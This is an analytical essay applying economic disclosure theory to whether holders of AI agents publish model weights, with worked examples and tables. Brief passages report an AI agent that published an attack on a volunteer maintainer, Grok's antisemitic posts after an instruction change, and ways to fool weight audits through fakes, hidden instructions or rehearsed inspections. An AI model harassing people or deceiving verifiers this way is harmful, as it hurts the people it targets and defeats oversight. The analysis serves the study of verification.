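A better check may not help the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a sender that fixes its rate of lying in advance and minds being caught only because it affects what the receiver believes. In the paper's example, politicians always want war and voters want only good wars. Suppose a quarter of possible wars are good and voters support a war if it has at least an even chance of being good. Without fact-checkers, politicians can call a third of the bad wars good and still win support. If fact-checkers catch half of all lies, politicians can lie about two-thirds of the bad wars, and as many lies get through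 as before. Voters gain only once fact-checkers catch more than two-thirds of the lies. A developer with many agents could likewise respond to better audits by faking more often.

In that model, the sender never reveals everything, whatever the detection rate. This result depends on the two sides having no interests in common. Balbuzanov (2019) found in *Lies and consequences* that when their interests partly agree, even weak lie detection can make full revelation possible.

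### The penalty that restores separation

The worst agent's holder fakes because failing the check costs it nothing. Suppose instead that a holder caught faking loses the deal and a further amount *k*. Faking then doesn't pay if

3*f* − (1 − *f*)*k* ≤ 0, or *k* ≥ 3*f*/(1 − *f*)

The other holders would be giving up an honest payment by faking, so a penalty that deters the worst agent's holder deters them too.

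| Chance that a fake passes | Worth of a passing copy of the best file if all three lower holders publish one | Penalty needed to deter faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 27 |
| 1 | 1.50 | None is large enough |

The penalty must equal the price of the best agent times the odds that a fake passes, meaning the chance that it passes divided by the chance that it is caught. The penalty must therefore be a ninth of the price if the check misses one fake in ten, and nine times the price if it misses nine in ten.

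A single value of *f* is a simplification. In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018), both the chance of catching a lie and the fine can depend on the truth and the agent's report. This matters for weights because the substitutes auditors find hardest to detect are models closely related to the published one. Suppose a copy of the best file passes the check 10% of the time, but the holder of the quality-0 agent could pass it off as quality 1 half the time. Deterring the lie about having the best agent requires a penalty of 0.33, while deterring the claim of quality 1 requires a penalty of 1, so the smaller lie determines how large the penalty has to be.

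Repeating the check helps if the results are independent. A fake that passes half the time has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row, which cuts the necessary penalty from 3 to about 0.1. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, relies on this in a proposed system for checking AI agreements between rival states, where a single failed check is enough to expose a cheat. But Cankaya also notes that a cheat can rehearse in secret on a replica of the inspection system. A trick perfected this way may work every time, in which case repeating the check adds nothing.

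Genuine files can also fail the check, and a large penalty then deters honest holders from publishing. Suppose 5% of genuine files fail. With *f* at 0.5 and a penalty of 3, the holder of the quality-1 agent expects 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 from publishing, which is still above 0. With *f* at 0.9 and a penalty of 27, it expects 0.95 − 1.35 = −0.40, so it stays silent for fear of a false alarm. Because the silent group now includes this honest holder, silent agents are worth 0.5 on average. The holder of the quality-2 agent expects 0.55 from publishing, so it only slightly prefers to publish.

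If the penalty deters every fake, then every file that fails the check is genuine, and the receiver knows it. Punishing the holder would then be pointless, but if holders expect leniency, they will start submitting fakes again. The two sides therefore have to settle beforehand when a failure will be punished. Cankaya wants them to agree on a procedure for tracing each mismatch to either an error or malice, since a cheat can blame a malfunction and an inspector that treats every bug as a violation will soon wreck the agreement.

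### Who could impose the penalty?

An AI agent is hard to penalise directly because it usually owns nothing a court could take, and shutting it down mostly hurts whoever was using it. So the penalty has to fall on the developer or the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent).

The receiver can refuse to deal again with a holder it catches cheating. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a detected deception either ends the relationship or triggers a punishment of limited length, and the limited punishment can support the same behaviour as ending the relationship. In the four-agent example, however, the threat fails to deter the one holder it needs to deter, the holder of the quality-0 agent, who would earn nothing from honest dealing in future and so has nothing to lose. The threat works only on a holder with other business at stake,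 such as a large developer whose other agents would come under suspicion.

A deposit would expose the others to a penalty. The sender leaves *k* with a neutral party before the check and forfeits it if the file turns out to be fake. An honest sender gets its money back, so refusing to pay the deposit looks much like refusing to publish, unless the firm is short of cash. Rival states would have as much trouble agreeing on who should hold the deposit as they would agreeing on a neutral host. The main penalty either could impose is to abandon the agreement, which hurts both.

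Sometimes nobody can find the party to penalise. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for a widely used Python library. The volunteer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent kept running for six days after the attack before its operator came forward, anonymously. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Fining any one of those companies would have punished a firm that hadn't written the agent's instructions and didn't know what it was for.

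### Genuine weights, hidden instructions

Published weights would have revealed little about MJ Rathbun in any case, because a receiver who studied the right weights without the agent's files would have been studying a different agent. Its personality came from a short text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Other files served as its memory, and it had tools for posting code and blog articles. The volunteer put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction.

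New instructions can radically change an agent's behavior within hours. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that its developer, xAI, blamed an update that had added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI had a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the model, and a different model might have ignored the same instructions. But if the explanation is right, anyone checking the weights that week would have found nothing wrong. After an earlier incident in May, xAI had promised that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review, according to Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force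 Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

Operators also rewrite instructions for ordinary reasons. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial team that rewrote its agent's instructions between two studies because participants found the agent repetitive. Both versions used the same model, but the first had to ask one question at a time and collect at least fifteen responses per session, while the second was a loosely controlled "conversation partner".

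A receiver can still learn something from an agent's weights. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants leave users in control of their own decisions, compared nine models under four conditions, one of which had no standing instructions. Instructions changed the scores, and models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained. A receiver could therefore use weights to tell a very good model from a mediocre one on that test, but not to rank two mediocre ones. But the test's instructions were general guidance, and an operator trying to deceive a particular receiver could write far more specific ones.

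In the earlier model, a hidden instruction is a deception with *f* = 1, because the published file is genuine and passes every check of the weights. No penalty for failing the check can therefore deter the sender. The receiver has to check the instructions as well, or accept that the weights reveal only part of what it wants to know.

### What survives of unraveling

A message is partially verifiable if it is true of several types of sender, so it rules out some types but leaves others possible. Escudé's example is a grade, which certifies that a sender falls within a range. Milgrom's salesman could always prove exactly what he knew, but a sender with only a grade to show can separate itself from senders with lower grades and not from worse senders with the same grade. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, identify a class of games in which a fully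 revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton use the term "partial unraveling" for the weaker outcome in which senders rule out some types without revealing their own.

In the supply contract example, the seller's agent runs on either a careful model or a careless one, and its private instructions are either to keep the contract or to drop it if a better offer comes. The four combinations are equally likely, and their qualities are again 0, 1, 2 and 3.

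| | Told to keep the contract | Told to drop it for a better offer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 3 | 1 |
| Careless model | 2 | 0 |

The buyer can verify the weights but not the instructions. The two agents in the top row share the same published weights, so the buyer pays 2 for either. If everyone were silent, the buyer would pay 1.5, so both holders of the careful model publish. The remaining agents are worth 1 on average, and their holders get 1 whether they publish or not. The buyer can now infer from silence that the model is careless, but not whether the agent will keep its word. The holder of the quality-0 agent gets 1 instead of 0, and the buyer pays more for the careful agent that will break the contract than for the careless one that will keep it.

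The meaning of silence depends on how much the hidden part matters. Suppose the model matters more than the instructions, so an agent with the careful model is worth 3 or 2, depending on its instructions, and one with the careless model is worth 1 or 0. The buyer pays 2.5 for an agent with published careful weights and 0.5 for one with unpublished weights. A holder of the careful model therefore loses 2 by staying silent, compared with 1 when the instructions mattered more.

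If sellers could also prove what their instructions were, unraveling would start again within each row. If a seller published its weights but withheld its instructions, buyers would suspect that it planned to drop the contract.

A sender can extend its disclosure only so far. It can show the weights, instructions, tools and memory of one agent, and prove that this agent wrote every reply, while another copy elsewhere sells the promised goods to someone else. To rule this out, the sender would have to prove that no such copy exists. Cankaya's proposed system would record every computation in a monitored data centre and would still need separate measures against hidden workloads. Its hardest case is a state that secretly runs an approved model, with exactly the declared weights, for a forbidden purpose.

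Jiang's hedge fund can't prove that its trading record is complete either. But when several excerpts of the record look equally good, the fund shows at least as much as the longest one, because a fund with a short history couldn't produce a long record. An operator that shows months of an agent's memory and logs could likewise gain an advantage over one that set up its agent yesterday, without proving that it has shown everything.

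Other informed parties can supply part of what the sender can't or won't prove. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied a decision maker who hears from several informed parties, each able to prove only some claims. If the decision maker knows that the parties' interests conflict, it can reach the right conclusion with surprisingly little proof. A rival supplier that knew about the seller's second agent would gladly tell the buyer. But a rival seldom knows another firm's private instructions, and an ally of the sender would have no reason to reveal them.

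A sender may also avoid finding out the answer. In Escudé's model, the sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver and privately chooses what to learn. If it can prove something that would raise the receiver's starting estimate even on the most sceptical reading, it reveals everything it has learned, even though its evidence is only partially verifiable. But because the sender still chooses what to learn, a weight holder could decline to test how its agent behaves with a particular set of tools, and would then have no bad result to hide.

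The two weaknesses compound each other. Suppose that half of all fakes pass, that nobody penalises the rest, and that instructions matter more than weights, as in the table above. Both holders of the careless model publish the careful one's file, and a passing file is worth only 1.67. If the receiver assumes that a silent holder has the careless model, it pays 1. The holder of the best agent then loses 0.67 by staying silent, and a modest reason for secrecy would explain its silence. If fakes rarely pass, fakers stand to lose a deposit or their reputation, and the check covers the instructions along with the weights, the same holder loses the full 3 and would need a very good reason to stay silent.

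## Does a cost of publishing excuse silence?

Uploading weights costs almost nothing, but their holder can lose a lot once other people have them. The publishing cost, *c*, is everything the holder loses by disclosing, apart from any change in what the receiver believes about quality. If *c* is high enough, a holder may keep excellent weights private, so a receiver that knows this should judge silence less harshly. How much less harshly depends on the size of *c* and on which agents' holders bear it.

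### What a holder loses by publishing

The most obvious loss from publishing is the holder's advantage over competitors. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, and anyone who downloads the weights can build on the result for free. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn that adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars. They also cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. If that is right, the advantage of secrecy fades quickly, and a holder that would never publish its newest model might lose little by publishing last year's. Some holders even expect to gain from publishing. Meta released its Llama models to win over developers, according to Nobel and colleagues, and for a holder in that position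 *c* could be negative.

Publication is also permanent. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, model an inventor who has to show an invention to an investor before the investor will pay for it. The investor can then use it without paying, and the inventor can't take the knowledge back. The inventor therefore shows nothing and settles for whatever the invention is worth without investment. The paper cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors never form because the founder fears imitation.

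Whether a weight holder is in the inventor's position depends on what it sells. If a buyer wants steel and the seller's agent only negotiates the contract, a copy of the agent gives the buyer no steel. But if the agent is the product, say a legal assistant that firms hire by the hour, a buyer with the weights can run its own copy and stop paying. In either case, publishing can't be undone, which is a reason to wait. A holder that stays silent this year can still publish next year, when it will know more about who would use the weights.

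Some of those users will be criminals. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, built on the open model GPT-J, and a pro-China propaganda network whose fake accounts used faces generated with StyleGAN. The developer of a published model can't patch other people's copies or enforce safeguards on them. However, *c* includes only the harm the holder itself suffers, through its reputation, legal bills or concern for the victims. A careless holder may have a low *c* even if publishing would be very dangerous for everyone else, so sceptical receivers could still push it into releasing its weights.

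Lawmakers can make the holder bear more of that harm. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers of the most advanced models safety duties that continued after release. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models could not have met these duties because they lose control of the copies. Because a holder can't take back published weights, it has to consider possible future laws as well as present ones. Published weights also give potential plaintiffs more to examine. An author who suspects that a developer trained on a pirated copy of their book could search the model for passages from it without the developer's knowledge.

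Publishing weights also makes an agent easier to exploit. Someone with a copy can calculate how small changes to a message would change the agent's reply and search for wording that gets it to accept a bad price, without sending the real agent any suspicious messages. An attacker without the weights has to experiment on the holder's server, where the holder may notice. DiGiovanni and Clifton's country faces the same kind of problem, because it shows inspectors its weak points along with its army. The holder can retrain its agent to remove a weakness, but it then has to publish again because the published weights are no longer the ones running.

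### The same cost for everyone

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a paper of 1983, showed what happens to unraveling when disclosure is costly. In the simplest version, every sender pays the same amount. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5, and that publishing costs every holder *c*. Let *s* be what the receiver pays for a silent agent. A holder publishes if

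*x* − *c* ≥ *s*

so the dividing line between publishing and silence is at *t* = *s* + *c*. The silent agents have qualities from 0 to *t* and are worth *t*/2 on average. A receiver that is right on average pays exactly that, so

*t*/2 = *t* − *c*, which gives *t* = 2*c* and *s* = *c*

As long as *c* is below one half, agents above 2*c* publish, and the receiver values a silent agent at *c*.

| Publishing cost | Agents whose holders publish | What a silent agent is worth on average | Total spent on publishing, per agent in the population |
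|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | Above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | Above 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | None | 0.5 | 0 |

At a cost of 0.1, silence is still a bad sign, because silent agents are worth on average a fifth as much as agents overall. At a cost of 0.4, silent agents are worth 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 for all agents, and some are worth almost 0.8. A receiver that refused to deal with any silent agent would then turn away four agents in five, most of them worth dealing with. A higher cost therefore excuses silence more, and a receiver needs at least a rough estimate of the cost before it can conclude anything from an agent's silence.

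Whether a cost of publishing excuses silence depends on the cost per deal, because a holder publishes once but every later receiver can see the weights. Suppose that publishing costs 10 in total and that the holder benefits from it in each deal its agent makes. The cost is 0.1 per deal if the agent has 100 deals ahead, and 0.4 if it has only 25. The same total cost is therefore a much better excuse for the holder of a rarely used agent than for the holder of a busy one. The difference is smaller if the cost grows with the holder's business, as it would if rivals used the weights to take the holder's customers.

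Whether a cost excuses silence also depends on how uncertain the receiver is about the agent's quality. Suppose a long track record shows that the quality is between 0.4 and 0.6. At a cost of 0.1, no agent in that range gains by publishing, so a silent agent is worth the average, 0.5. When quality could be anything from 0 to 1, the same cost left a silent agent worth only 0.1. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) works through a similar model, in which a manufacturer has private news about next year's demand. The manufacturer generally discloses more often as the market's uncertainty grows, though Verrecchia notes that other models predict the opposite. If his model is the better guide to weights, new and unfamiliar agents will find it hardest to use the cost of publishing as an excuse for silence.

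The last column of the table shows the holders' total spending on publishing. In this example that spending is wasted, since publishing only moves money between holders. At a cost of 0.1, everyone whose agent is worth more than 0.2 publishes, but only those above 0.6 end up with more than the 0.5 they would have received if nobody could publish. Those between 0.2 and 0.6 publish only because staying silent would leave them with even less. Before learning how good its agent is, a holder would therefore want to commit to never publishing. Verrecchia makes the same point about companies, which can often do better by setting a disclosure policy before the news arrives than by deciding afterwards.

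Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, even when the information is useful to others, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure rather than require disclosure. He also warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent their goods. Holders of weights can sometimes misrepresent them. A receiver may also use weights to avoid a dangerous agent, but the example omits this benefit because its receiver only sets a price.

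### Costs that excuse nothing

Unraveling can lead to full disclosure even when disclosure has a cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove that an equilibrium in which everyone discloses exists exactly when the cost never exceeds the sender's value. Quality in their model is never below zero, and zero is the worst a receiver could believe. They describe the claim that any cost, however small, prevents full disclosure as common but incorrect, and quote a 2010 review of research on financial reporting as an example.

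To prove this, suppose that publishing never costs a holder more than its agent is worth, so *x* − *c* is never negative. If every holder publishes, the receiver never encounters silence and is free to believe that a silent agent would be worthless. Given that belief, a silent holder gets 0 and a publishing holder gets at least 0, so no holder gains by staying silent. Now suppose that publishing would cost some holder more than its agent is worth. That holder would get less than 0 by publishing and at least 0 by staying silent, so it stays silent and disclosure is incomplete.

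A fixed cost fails this test whenever some agents are worth less than *c*, which is why the holders of the lowest-quality agents stayed silent in the last example. A cost that shrinks with quality can pass it. Let quality again be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let publishing cost a share θ of the agent's quality, so the holder of an agent of quality *x* keeps (1 − θ)*x* after publishing. This would be realistic if rivals gained more from copying a better agent.

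At θ = 0.4, publishing takes 40% of every agent's value, and still all the holders publish. If they all stayed silent, the receiver would pay 0.5 for each agent. The holder of the best agent would get 0.6 by publishing, and every holder with an agent worth more than 0.83 would also get more than 0.5, so they would all publish. The remaining agents are worth 0.42 on average. At that price, holders of agents worth more than 0.69 publish, and the average falls to 0.35. Each round removes the best sixth of those still silent, so the average keeps falling toward zero. The average cost here is 0.2. If every holder had to pay a flat 0.2 instead, those with agents worth less than 0.4 would stay silent, and the receiver would value their agents at 0.2. Two costs with the same average can therefore lead the receiver to draw different conclusions from silence, because a flat cost, unlike a proportional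 one, takes a larger share of value from worse agents.

When θ is above one half, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but total silence is one too. At θ = 0.6, the holder of the best agent would keep only 0.4 after publishing, less than the 0.5 it gets when everyone is silent. So no holder has a reason to publish, and the receiver is right to pay 0.5. If the receiver instead believed that unpublished agents were worthless, every holder would publish, even though all would be better off if nobody did.

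Bertomeu and colleagues argue that total silence is the more plausible of these two outcomes. They apply economist Joseph Farrell's test of whether senders could credibly propose a new interpretation of their messages. At θ = 0.6, the holders could ask the receiver to treat silence as average. Since all of them would gain from this, the silent group would be average, and the receiver could safely agree. More generally, they show that full disclosure fails this test whenever another equilibrium exists in which some senders stay silent. Their existence result therefore establishes that unraveling can happen despite a cost, but not that it will happen whenever holders can afford to publish.

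Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full revelation is possible even when some holders would lose money by disclosing, provided they can visibly waste money. Suppose publishing costs a flat 0.4. The holder of an agent worth 0.3 would lose by publishing, but it could spend 0.3 on something useless, and the receiver could take that exact sum as a sign that the agent is worth 0.3. The holder would be paid 0.3 and be left with nothing, the same as if it had spent any other amount below 0.4. This is an equilibrium, but holders would keep only 0.18 on average, against 0.42 when those with agents worth less than 0.8 stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that holders would settle on an outcome that leaves so many of them with nothing.

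### How bad could a silent agent be?

Even a flat cost may fail to excuse silence if there is no limit to how bad an agent can be. For a holder on the dividing line between publishing and silence, the cost must equal the gap between its own agent's quality and the average quality of the agents below it. When quality has a floor, this gap shrinks to zero near the bottom, so even a small cost matches it somewhere. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which the gap never falls below 1. Quality follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its average of zero and long tails on both sides. A cost of 0.9 is therefore always worth paying to avoid being grouped with the agents below, and no equilibrium exists in which some holders stay silent.

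This seems relevant to AI agents, since a malicious agent could harm a receiver far more than a good one could help it. But a receiver that can walk away declines to deal with a silent holder and pays it nothing, so a silent holder never does worse than zero. Holders of agents worth less than *c* therefore stay silent and accept the refusal. The long tail forces everyone to publish only when the receiver can't walk away, as when two neighbouring states have to live with each other's agents.

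A cost of publishing can also fail to excuse silence when receivers read the weights imperfectly. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) studies firms whose disclosures investors read with random errors. A firm that is barely good enough to disclose benefits from these errors, because investors know that the other disclosing firms are better and partly mistake it for one of them. When the cost of disclosure is small, this benefit outweighs it and every firm discloses. At higher costs there are two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, a rise in the cost makes firms disclose more often. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu think this could explain why measures of how much firms stand to lose to competitors don't reliably predict how often they disclose. A receiver that only roughly understands a model's weights may be in a similar position, provided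 that its errors are random and the holder can't predict them.

In the four-agent example, a small fixed cost of publishing doesn't change what the receiver learns. Suppose publishing costs every holder 0.4. If agents 0 and 1 were both silent, the receiver would pay 0.5 for each, but the holder of agent 1 could publish and keep 0.6, so that holder publishes, as do the holders of agents 2 and 3. The holder of agent 0 would lose 0.4 by publishing and stays silent, but the receiver can still identify agent 0 because it is the only one unpublished. The same is true for any cost below 0.5, because the agents' values are 1 apart, and the best agent in a silent group of two or more is therefore worth at least 0.5 more than the group's average.

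A small cost is enough to excuse silence when the differences in value get smaller towards the bottom. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers people who hold accurate but ageing observations of something that keeps changing. Fresh observations are worth more than stale ones, but an extra day hardly matters once an observation is very stale. The holder of an old observation therefore gains almost nothing by proving that it isn't older still. If certification has any cost, only people with fresh enough observations certify them.

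There may also be more than one correct way to read silence. In the earlier example where 97 agents in 100 had quality 3, a publishing cost of 0.1 keeps everyone silent if receivers pay 2.94 for a silent agent, which is then the right price. But if receivers pay nothing for a silent agent, everyone except the holder of the worst agent publishes, and zero is the right price. Bertomeu and colleagues describe a population of two overlapping groups, one better than the other, in which publishing costs a flat 3 and a silent sender could be worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Even a receiver that knew the exact cost and spread of quality would still need to know which of these values the senders expected.

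### When the best agents cost the most to publish

So far, the silent agents have been the worst ones or the whole population. That changes if holders of the best agents lose much more by publishing than other holders do. In the four-agent example, suppose that only the holder of the quality-3 agent loses anything by publishing, and that it loses 3.5, perhaps because its rivals badly want a copy. Publishing would leave that holder with −0.5, so it stays silent whatever the receiver believes.

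The other holders can now hide behind it. If agents 0, 1 and 3 are silent, they are worth

(0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 4/3

on average. The holder of agent 1 prefers this to the 1 it would get by publishing, and the holder of agent 2 prefers to publish and get 2. Only agent 2's weights become public. A receiver that meets a silent agent could be dealing with the best agent or the worst, and it pays 4/3 for either. If it followed the original argument and treated silence as proof of the lowest quality, it would turn away the best agent on the market.

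The 2026 condition predicts this failure, since the cost of 3.5 is more than the best agent is worth. If the cost to its holder were 2, every holder could afford to publish, and full disclosure would again be possible. But the best agent's holder would keep only 1 after publishing and could get 4/3 by staying silent. Full disclosure and silence by that holder would then both be stable, and the receiver would have to know which one holders expect. Silence always indicates agent 0 only when the cost to the best agent's holder is below 5/3.

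| Cost to the holder of the best agent | What a silent agent could be | What the receiver pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/3 and 3 | 0, or any of 0, 1 and 3, depending on what holders and receivers expect | 0 or 4/3 |
| Above 3 | 0, 1 or 3 | 4/3 |

Even with a cost like this, silence isn't evidence that an agent is better than average. A holder publishes only if its agent's quality, minus the cost, is at least what it would get by staying silent, which is the average quality of silent agents. Every published agent is therefore at least as good as the average silent one, so the silent average can't be higher than the average for all agents. In the example, the silent average is 4/3, below the overall average of 1.5. This can fail if some holders gain from publishing for other reasons, as Meta did by attracting developers. They may publish mediocre agents, and the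 silent agents can then be better on average than the published ones.

Whether the cost of publishing rises with quality depends on what the receiver values. If the receiver wants a capable agent, the cost probably rises, because the most capable weights are the most useful to rivals and criminals. If it mainly wants an agent that keeps its promises, there is less reason to expect the cost to rise. A rival that wanted the underlying abilities would value an honest agent and a dishonest one about equally if both were trained from the same base model. The cost is then nearly the same for both, and the receiver can use the fixed-cost calculation, in which silent agents are the worse ones.

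A receiver can sometimes estimate the cost of publishing from public facts. Suppose a firm has built its negotiating agent by lightly retraining a model whose weights anyone can download. Rivals and criminals already have access to nearly everything in the file, so publishing the retrained version gives them little. The firm has a poor excuse for silence unless the retraining contains valuable trade secrets or publication would make the agent much easier to exploit. A developer whose agent runs on the most capable model in the world has a much better excuse, so a receiver should treat its silence as weaker evidence that it is hiding something. Often, though, only the holder knows what publishing would cost, and the receiver then has to allow for the possibility that a silent holder found the cost too high.

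## What if the receiver does not know whether the agent could publish?

Some senders cannot publish their agent's weights. A firm that rents its agent's model from another company does not have the weights, so its silence is not evidence of how good the agent is. But a firm that has the weights and prefers not to publish them can also stay silent, and a receiver may be unable to tell the two firms apart. Dye uncertainty, named after the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, is the receiver's doubt about whether a silent sender was able to disclose. It is measured by *q*, the probability that a sender cannot disclose.

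### Hiding among senders that cannot publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. The usual disclosure costs can't explain that silence. Later economists took up the explanation that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this doubt leads to partial disclosure, an equilibrium in which some managers disclose and others stay silent.

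The managers who can't disclose in Dye's model lack information, whereas a firm that rents its model may know exactly how its agent behaves and lack only the weights. The mathematics is the same as long as whether a firm can publish is unrelated to its agent's quality, because the receiver's best estimate for a firm that can't publish is then the average quality of all agents.

Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that publishing is free for those who can do it. Let *s* be what the receiver pays for a silent agent. A sender that can publish does so if its agent is worth at least *s*. The silent group therefore contains all the unable senders, whose agents are worth ½ on average, and the able senders with agents between 0 and *s*, which are worth *s*/2 on average. A receiver that is right on average pays

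*s* = [*q* · ½ + (1 − *q*)*s* · *s*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*s*² + 2*qs* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

*s* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

This is both the value of silence and the cutoff between able senders that publish and those that don't. The share of all agents that stay silent is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which simplifies to √*q*.

| Senders that cannot publish | Agents that stay silent | Silent senders that could have published | What a silent agent is worth on average |
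|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 4% | 20% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 64% | 80% | 20% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 100% | None | 0.5 |

If only one sender in a hundred is unable to publish, one in ten stays silent, and nine in ten of those do so by choice. The receiver pays 0.09 for every silent agent. Agents from senders who can't publish are worth 0.5 on average, so the receiver underpays for them by an average of 0.41. Agents from senders who choose silence are worth about 0.045 on average, so the receiver overpays for them by about 0.045. The receiver therefore breaks even only when nine senders choose silence for each one who can't publish. A little doubt about whether senders can publish thus leads many who can to stay silent, but silence is still a very bad sign, since the average agent is worth more than five times as much as a silent one.

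The four-agent example gives a similar result. If a tenth of senders can't publish, the receiver values an unpublished agent at 0.46 instead of 0. Holders of agent 1 can still get 1 by publishing, so only holders of agent 0 hide. Once more than a third of senders can't publish, holders of agent 1 hide too. Holders of agents 2 and 3 publish whenever they can, no matter how many others can't.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, proves that the dividing line is always below the average quality, because the silent group mixes average agents with worse ones. A receiver that sees no published weights can therefore conclude that either the sender was unable to publish or the agent is worse than average. The receiver can't conclude this when senders stay silent because of the cost of publishing. At a flat cost of 0.4, senders with agents worth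 almost 0.8 stayed silent.

A track record also affects inability and cost differently. When a long record showed that an agent's quality was between 0.4 and 0.6, a cost of 0.1 kept every holder silent, because publishing could gain them too little. When some senders are instead unable to publish, Smith shows for normally distributed quality that the share of senders that disclose depends on neither the average nor the spread, and the same holds for the uniform case. With a quarter of senders unable to publish, half stay silent whether quality ranges from 0 to 1 or from 0.4 to 0.6. In the narrower range, a silent agent is worth 0.47, so a sender loses little by staying silent, but a sender with a good agent still publishes because publishing is free.

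### Who has the weights?

Most firms that offer agents do not own the models inside them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Most of the other agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and nine of the 30 let the user choose among providers. For example, Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, supports only OpenAI's models. A business that sets up a Breeze agent writes its instructions but can't inspect the model, and neither the business nor HubSpot can publish the weights.

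Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found much the same among firms that build agents for their own use or for customers. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 17 used closed models, and 70% of the agents they studied relied on instructing an existing model without retraining its weights. *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026) reports that the leading systems that use several cooperating agents to build factory simulations rely only on closed models. It adds that cloud providers update these models continually and without explanation, so an operator may not know whether its agent ran on the same weights last month.

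If 17 in 20 senders could not publish, a silent agent would be worth 0.48, nearly as much as an average one, so a receiver would learn almost nothing from silence. But Pan and colleagues found their teams partly through their professional networks, and warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some of the teams also worked at large technology companies with AI laboratories, and a company that uses its own closed model has the weights.

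Rented models may also be better than average, which would raise the expected value of a silent agent further. The teams in the interviews tested the most powerful models they could get and picked the one that worked best, which was usually closed. Suppose that a quarter of senders are unable to publish and that their agents are worth 0.8 on average, while the other agents are spread evenly from 0 to 1 as before. A silent agent is then worth 0.47 on average instead of 0.33. This applies when the receiver wants a capable agent. There is less reason to expect rented models to be better if the receiver mainly wants an agent that keeps its promises.

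The agent itself is even less likely than its operator to have the weights. An agent on a rented model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. Even when one company both develops the model and runs the agent, the agent may be unable to access its own weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works through a virtual browser and a sealed-off terminal with limited network access, according to Staufer and colleagues. It would be a mistake to ask such an agent for its weights and take offence at a refusal, so the receiver has to ask whoever holds them.

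A sender that has the weights may be obliged not to release them. For example, a company that runs another developer's closed model on its own servers may have agreed by contract to keep the weights secret. It could still break the contract and pay damages, so the contract makes publishing expensive, perhaps ruinously so, but not impossible. A developer's own security rules are a weaker excuse for not publishing, because the developer wrote them and can make an exception.

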